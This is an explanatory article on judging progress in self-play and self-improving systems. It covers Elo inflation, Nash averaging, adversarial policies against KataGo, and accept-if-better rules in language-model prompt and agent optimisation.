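A won match shows that the new version is better than the incumbent when the two play each other, provided the result wasn't luck. People often take it to mean more than that. It could be read as support for four different claims:

1. The new version beats the incumbent.
2. It also beats all the earlier versions.
3. It does better than the incumbent did against outsiders, such as people and unrelated programs.
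4. It is harder to exploit, so a best response would score less against it than against the incumbent.

Only the first claim follows from the match. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the rock player beat the scissors player and replaced it, but on average it loses to the paper player, an earlier incumbent. Against an outside opponent that always plays paper, the rock player scores 30%, while the scissors player it replaced scores 70%. The rock and scissors players are equally exploitable. Examples from real training runs are less extreme.

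### How self-play Elo becomes inflated

Tian and colleagues calculated a self-play Elo for ELF OpenGo's main run twice, once by comparing versions 25,000 training steps apart and once by comparing versions 50,000 steps apart. Both ratings rose almost steadily, but the one based on more closely spaced versions rose further. The extra points can't reflect extra strength, because both ratings describe the same training run. Selection bias can't explain them either, since the run had no gate.

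The rating ignores results against older versions, and it also depends on the number of comparisons, because adding up the differences works only if Elo predicts every match correctly. Suppose B scores 75% against A, and C scores 75% against B. Each result corresponds to a 191-point lead, so C's self-play Elo is 382 points above A's, which predicts a score of 90%. If C scores 85% against A, its lead measured directly is only 301 points. Including B therefore adds about 80 points to C's lead, even though every match result is accurate.

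Gains in self-play can also be much smaller against other engines. In 2018, Leela Chess Zero's test run gained 270 points in self-play between networks 10017 and 10028. In a forum post, *Something goes wrong with lc0 since yesterday?*, Laskos (2018) reported that the newer network was only 50 to 60 points better against conventional chess engines. He played only 200 games with each network, but chance would typically shift his estimate of the gain by about 35 points at most, and that estimate was more than 200 points below the self-play figure.

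A network can also improve against other opponents without beating an older version in self-play. Another user in the same discussion reported that network 464 of the project's main run had done well against outside engines but was about 30 points behind the older network 390 in self-play. A strict gate might have rejected network 464 because of that gap.

### Nash averaging

A round robin, in which every version plays every other, provides the results that self-play Elo leaves out. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed a way to turn those results into ratings, called Nash averaging. It works in three steps:

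1. Convert each win rate w into log-odds, ln(w / (1 − w)). This is zero for a 50% win rate, positive for a higher one and negative for a lower one.
2. Treat the table of log-odds as a game in which two people each choose a mixture of versions, and find its Nash equilibrium. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
3. Rate each version by its average log-odds against that mixture.

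If m_j is the weight of version j in the mixture and w_ij is version i's win rate against it, version i's rating is

n_i = Σ m_j · ln(w_ij / (1 − w_ij))

No version can have a rating above zero, because it would then beat the equilibrium mixture. Every version in the mixture has a rating of exactly zero.

The table below gives made-up results for four successive versions, with each row showing one version's win rates.

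| Version | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Self-play Elo | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 30% | 35% | 5% | 0 | −2.94 |
| B | 70% | – | 40% | 30% | 147 | −0.85 |
| C | 65% | 60% | – | 20% | 218 | −1.39 |
| D | 95% | 70% | 80% | – | 458 | 0 |

D beats all the others, so the equilibrium mixture consists only of D, and each Nash average is the log-odds of beating D. C beat B, so the self-play Elo went up by 70 points. But C wins only 20% of its games against D, compared with B's 30%, so C's Nash average is lower.

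Something similar happened in ELF OpenGo's run, where Nash averaging showed a decline between 300,000 and 400,000 steps that did not appear in the self-play Elo. The decline means that the program was getting worse against the strongest mixture of versions from the whole run, but not necessarily against every version. In the example, C's average win rate against the other three versions is 48%, slightly higher than B's 47%, so whether training went backwards between B and C depends on which opponents matter.

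The equilibrium contains more than one version when the strongest players form a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues describe such a cycle among two variants of the 2016 AlphaGo and an older Go program, Zen. The variant with only a value network won 70% of its games against the one with only a policy network. The policy variant won every game against Zen, and Zen won 60% against the value variant. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. Lowering the 100% result to 99%, to avoid infinite log-odds, gives an equilibrium of 79% value variant, 7% policy variant and 14% Zen, and all three have a Nash average of zero.

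In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, adding copies of a player can change average scores but doesn't affect Nash averaging. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of another kind of game, in which adding a copy changes the equilibrium.

The ratings can be unstable, though. Suppose A beats B in 82% of games, B beats C in 82%, and A and C are almost even. If C is slightly ahead of A, the three form a cycle and all have a rating of zero. If A is slightly ahead, it beats both the others, and B's rating drops to −1.5. In a match of ordinary length, chance could easily decide whether A or C comes out ahead. The method also doesn't measure performance against opponents outside the table, so a round robin of one program's checkpoints can't support the third claim.

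### What outside opponents add

Minigo's developers had doubts about the third claim after their fourteenth run. A change to the search had made version 14 the first that could reliably handle ladders, which are long forced chases. It beat version 12, which was bad at ladders. According to *Results*, the developers couldn't tell whether version 14 was stronger overall or was "just bullying v12 around" with ladders and collecting easy rating points.

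A longer match between the two versions wouldn't have helped, because version 14 would have kept winning in the same way. The developers concluded that the improvement was real because version 14 also succeeded against outside opponents, including the Leela Zero network mentioned earlier. They then planned to add outside opponents to their regular rating matches.

Outside opponents are informative only if they are varied. During Minigo's second run, its results on a public server for Go programs fell into two groups, depending on whether the opponent could exploit Minigo's weakness at ladders. Many of the other programs were versions of Leela Zero with similar styles, which distorted the ratings further and made the results against them partly redundant.

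In Go and chess, the gains from self-play have largely carried over to opponents outside training. AlphaZero trained only against itself, but in 100-game matches it beat Stockfish, a recent computer chess champion, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo, the reigning computer shogi champion, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. Silver and colleagues also played matches against Stockfish from each of the 12 most common human openings, and AlphaZero won those too, so its strength didn't depend on a few openings it had come to prefer in self-play.

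ELF OpenGo provides similar evidence. An early prototype won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, and 980 of 998 decided games against Leela Zero. The main run matched that prototype after about a million steps and won 60% of games against it by the end. The prototype came from the same project, so it was only partly an outside opponent, but its wins against professionals had already shown that it was strong.

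### The adversaries that beat KataGo

The fourth claim is the hardest to support, and the clearest evidence against it comes from KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, called an adversary, specifically to beat KataGo's strongest network at the time. The adversary played its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

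An untrained network plays at random and would lose every game to KataGo, so the adversary first trained against early KataGo checkpoints that played without search. It moved on to a harder opponent once it was winning more than 50% of its games, a threshold later raised to 75%. The researchers turned off KataGo's gate for the adversary and found that training was stable enough without it.

The first adversary exploited a flaw in how KataGo decided to end the game. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained a second adversary, which exploited a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

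KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it considers for each move. The researchers estimate that it surpasses the best humans at around 128 visits. These are the second adversary's results against the network without the added rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
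| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

If each side played both colours equally often, KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50. More search made KataGo less exploitable, but searching 10 million visits takes over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer.

The adversary is a poor Go player. It lost to one of the researchers, a novice, and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, in more than 2,300 games on a public server. This is the case mentioned earlier of a program that beats a superhuman player but loses to amateurs. So a top program can have serious weaknesses even if cycles are rare among strong players.

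Despite this result, KataGo had made real progress. It beats strong players who play normally, and people had used it for about three years without finding this weakness, as far as the researchers know. But its success against outsiders didn't make it hard to exploit.

A stricter gate probably wouldn't have helped, because KataGo's incumbents didn't play the way the adversary does. The weakness also appears in Leela Zero, which had a 55% gate, and in ELF OpenGo, which had none. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

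KataGo's training had removed some weaknesses while adding others. The finished adversary did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through that training, but not against a much earlier and weaker one. An adversary trained to beat that early network did badly against the later ones. Wang and colleagues concluded that different checkpoints have different weaknesses, so a stronger checkpoint can lose to an opponent that a weaker one can beat.

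### Attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new network using only 32 visits. But after more training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later KataGo networks and added two of their own (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. KataGo's networks at the time worked mainly from local patterns, which might have explained why they misjudged large rings.

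All the defended networks lost many games to newly trained adversaries:

| Defended network | Its visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These adversaries all used variations of the ring attack. Another adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by exploiting a different weakness, in which the network gave away stones for no reason. That attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

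The nine-round defence also shows that beating every past opponent doesn't make a program hard to exploit. The final network could beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but at 512 visits it lost 81% of its games to a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the network.

The defences did make attacks more difficult. The same adversary won only 4% of its games when the network used 4,096 visits, and further training stopped helping. The expert also found the newer networks harder to beat. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, reports that he needed more than 20 attempts to copy one of the new attacks. With another, he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third try.

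Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play partly causes these weaknesses, because an opponent that plays the same way gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions. They suggest that a league or DeepNash's method might find and correct the weaknesses, but they didn't test either. Their transformer result suggests that KataGo's switch to transformers in 2026 won't necessarily solve the problem, though that result isn't conclusive because their network was much weaker than KataGo and had a different design.

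### Which measurement supports which claim?

| Measurement | Claim it can support | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Match against the incumbent | The new version beats the incumbent | Tests only one opponent |
| Round robin | It beats the earlier versions | All the versions may share a weakness |
| Matches against outsiders | It does better against outsiders | Covers only the styles of the chosen opponents |
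| Trained best response | It is harder to exploit | The attacker may miss a weakness |

A round robin takes many more games than a chain of matches between consecutive versions. With 30 versions, there are 435 pairs to test instead of 29. Using fewer, widely spaced versions reduces the number of games.

Measuring progress with outside opponents requires comparing the new and old versions' results against the same players. Those players also need to be strong enough, because a program that already wins 98% of its games against an opponent, as ELF OpenGo's prototype did against Leela Zero, has little room to show further progress.

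Training a best response usually takes more computing power than the other options. Training the adversary that beat KataGo took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, although an earlier checkpoint of the adversary, trained with about half that amount, already won most of its games. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computing power. It searches for situations that a program handles badly and doesn't require training an opponent.

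To show that one version is harder to exploit than another, developers would need to train a separate attacker against each, with the same budget. Even then, as with AlphaStar's exploiters, a low win rate might only mean that the attacker was weak. In the nine-round experiment, three of the defended networks seemed fairly safe because the adversaries trained against them did badly, but the final adversary, which trained for longer, beat all three.

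## How is the rule used when language models play or write the players?

Researchers now train language models by having them play games, and use them to write game-playing programs. The two main self-play examples below, Digital Red Queen and SPIRAL, have no gate. Accept-if-better rules are more common when a language model revises a prompt or a program and tests each version on a fixed set of tasks. Such a rule can't cycle back to an earlier version, as a series of matches can, but it can still accept a candidate that scored well by luck, or get stuck.

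### Digital Red Queen: programs that fight each other

In the 1984 game Core War, small programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. They share one memory, and each tries to crash the others by overwriting their instructions. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to write and modify warriors. Their method works in rounds:

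1. Start with one warrior.
2. Search for a new warrior that does as well as possible in battles against all the earlier champions at once.
3. Add the best one found to the list of champions, and start the next round.

A warrior scores points for as long as it survives, and more when fewer opponents are left. It doesn't have to reach a set score to become champion. A warrior that loses to some of its predecessors can therefore still join the list, although the dominance tournament would have rejected it.

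Within a round, the search sorts warriors into cells by how many processes they start and how much memory they use. It applies an accept-if-better rule in each cell, so a new warrior replaces the current one only if it scores higher. When the researchers used a single cell, so that only the best warrior survived, the search found weaker champions, especially in later rounds. Weak but unusual warriors had apparently been useful starting points.

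The researchers also varied how many past champions each new warrior faced, in 96 runs that each began with a different human-written warrior. Having new warriors face up to ten past champions instead of only the latest one reduced the number of three-way cycles among champions by 77%. Some of the cycles may be due to chance, because each result was an average of only 20 battles.

The researchers played the champions against 317 human-written warriors from outside the runs. The share that a champion beat or tied rose over the rounds, even in runs where each new champion trained against only the previous one, so those runs made real progress despite having many cycles. They did keep some memory of earlier champions, because each search started with all of them and could build on their code.

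Training against a single opponent worked much less well. The researchers ran one search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Of these warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one of the resulting programs, but the average program beat or tied only 27.9%. One warrior from the multi-round runs beat or tied 85%, but the researchers picked it as an example of strong play, so it isn't typical.

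*CodeClash* (2025) used a rule closer to a gate. Language models wrote Core War programs to climb a ladder of 264 human-written programs, and a model advanced only if it beat its current opponent. None reached the top. The opponents were fixed, so a model couldn't appear to progress by cycling through its own versions.

### A "gatekeeper" that is not a gate

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rewrite programs that play a capture-the-flag game with three players per team. Each new champion joined the opponent pool as a "gatekeeper". But a candidate's score was a weighted average over all opponents, so a candidate could lose to the gatekeeper and still rank first.

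With the better of two language models, the resulting programs won 61.7% of games against five opponents kept out of training. The best competing method won 34.2% with the same language model.

It is harder to tell which part of the method helped. In early experiments, scores from three games per opponent barely correlated with scores from 20 to 40 games, so the researchers retested promising programs over 20 games. Removing these retests lowered the final score from 0.521 to 0.385, but removing the method's two other new features as well gave a higher score, 0.432. The researchers ran each reduced version only once, and the full method's scores typically varied by about 0.11 between runs, so chance could explain much of the difference.

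*PolicyEvolve* (2025) also keeps a pool of programs written by a language model. When its versions played one another, the newer ones had higher Elo ratings. The ratings are evidence that newer versions beat older ones, but not that they would do better against other opponents.

### SPIRAL: a language model that plays itself

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains the language model itself. The current model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a simple negotiation game, with no gate or opponent pool. It writes out its reasoning before each move, and training makes the reasoning and moves that led to wins more likely.

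For comparison, the researchers trained other models against fixed opponents, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. These are the win rates at three points in training:

| Training step | Self-play model against itself 16 steps earlier | Model trained against Gemini, playing Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52.3% | 0% |
| 128 | 51.7% | 37.5% |
| 384 | 50.9% | 62.5% |

Liu and colleagues see the steady win rate in self-play as a sign that the opponent remained challenging, and the rising win rate against Gemini as a sign that the model was learning to exploit a fixed opponent. However, a self-play model would also win about half its games if it had almost stopped improving or was cycling through the same strategies. Assuming no draws, AlphaGo Zero's gate would have passed these self-play versions only about 5% to 13% of the time.

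Games against an outside model are better evidence. Self-play raised one model's average win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash from 18.7% to 59.5% over six games, three of which it had not trained on. But a model trained to follow instructions, without the game training, had a win rate of 57.6%. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning to follow the rules and answer in the right format.

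The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the games improved reasoning outside the games. The next table shows average scores on eight tests, mostly of mathematics and science. The model in the third column learned by imitating 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
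| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play did best in every row, but the gains were only 1 to 2 percentage points for the last two models, which had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason. Training against a random opponent made the model collapse, and training against fixed language models helped at first and then levelled off. The researchers didn't try an opponent pool or a gate, so their results favour self-play over a single fixed opponent but don't show that always training against the latest checkpoint is the best form of self-play.

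*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) shows why the choice of test opponent matters. In the study, a language model was trained against a frozen copy of its starting version in a game between a hider and a seeker. In 50-round matches, the final checkpoint gained about 27 points against a simple program, roughly broke even with a more sophisticated one, and lost about 11 points to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model's results also didn't improve steadily across six checkpoints, so the newest one wasn't necessarily the best.

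### Why a fixed score cannot cycle

If a candidate replaces the incumbent only when its true score on a fixed set of tasks is higher, a replaced version can never return, because the scores put all versions in a single order, as in a transitive game. The same is true of average scores against a fixed panel of opponents. When the gate uses matches against the incumbent, each promotion changes the opponent, so the scores aren't all on one scale.

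Using a benchmark, or fixed set of test tasks, isn't enough to prevent cycles if the rule still compares versions in pairs. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, point out that a rule can cycle if it accepts whichever version is better in most categories, even if there is no noise. Here is an example:

| Version | Arithmetic | Geometry | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
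| B | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

If version B beats version A in arithmetic and geometry, C beats B in arithmetic and logic, and A beats C in geometry and logic, a majority rule could promote the three in turn forever. A rule based on the average would stop at whichever came first. Asking a language model which of two versions is better can also produce cycles.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

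Even with a fixed score, a system can get stuck at a version that no small change improves. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by keeping an archive of old versions. Its system is a coding agent made up of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. The agent rewrites the program but doesn't change the model.

In each of 80 iterations, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the records of its test results, chooses an improvement and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whether or not it scores higher than its parent, so the system has no gate on performance.

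The researchers compared this method with two others that chose the parent differently. SWE-bench tests agents on problems from real software projects, and Polyglot tests them on exercises in several programming languages.

| Choice of parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No changes (starting agent) | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Latest working version, no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
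| Any agent in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Always modifying the latest version worked for AlphaZero but hardly helped this system, because a rewrite can easily break an agent. Without the archive, only 32.5% of new agents could still edit code. Like Pollack and Blair's backgammon program, the system needed a way to avoid building on bad versions.

Always choosing the best agent so far amounts to an accept-if-better rule. It did much better than using the latest version, but not as well as the full archive. Two changes in the final SWE-bench agent's lineage lowered the score, and an accept-if-better rule would have rejected both. The Polyglot result is weaker evidence for the archive, because the 8-point gap is a difference of only four tasks.

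The Polyglot results also show how selection can exaggerate progress. The best agent scored 24 points higher than the starting agent on the 50 tasks used to compare agents, but only 16.5 points higher on the full benchmark (30.7% against 14.2%). Some of the improvement was clearly general, since the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides the search using the performance of whole family lines instead of single agents.

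### Noise, overfitting and hidden losses

Many systems keep any change that raises the average score on a small test set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models whose prompts had little room for improvement. With a test set of 40 questions, the rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On a separate set of 120 questions, 72% to 100% of those changes brought no gain.

ZayxShawn's alternative, PACE, uses only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. It starts with a value of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 for each question the candidate wins and by 0.5 for each one it loses, and accepts the candidate if the value reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, as are ten wins and one loss. This is equivalent to an SPRT that compares win rates of 50% and 75%, but with no lower limit. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance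 of passing. In the same experiment, PACE accepted almost no candidates.

Reusing the same questions also causes overfitting. Hamm and Zhang let a language model revise a prompt 100 times, keeping each revision that scored higher on the same 60 questions. The final score overstated the true gain by 4.6 percentage points, or by 6.8 if the model could see the questions. With 240 questions, the error was about 1 point. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes giving the system that suggests changes no feedback except which ones passed, so that it learns less about the test set.

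An average score can also rise while the system loses particular skills. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that changes accepted because they raised the average score broke between 2.5% and 42.8% of the tasks the agent could already solve, depending on the benchmark and language model. Their rule, SAGE, counts the tasks a change fixes and the tasks it breaks, and accepts the change only if the fixes reliably outweigh the losses. It had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of benchmark and model.

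In Hamm and Zhang's experiments, keeping every apparent improvement raised the final score by 44 points on average, while four stricter rules raised it by 34 to 40. But in 7 of the 15 runs that kept every apparent improvement, the system at some point used a prompt that scored more than 20 points below the original in one category. These losses had always disappeared by the end of the run, so testing only the final prompt would have missed them.

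Checking each category against the previous version doesn't fully solve this problem. If the rule allows a loss of 5 points each time, a category could lose 50 points over ten accepted changes. Hamm and Zhang suggest comparing each category with its starting level or the best level it has reached. In simulations where improving one category often harmed another, when the rule checked only the previous version, some category fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 20% to 58% of runs. With either of the suggested comparisons, this happened in fewer than 1% of runs.
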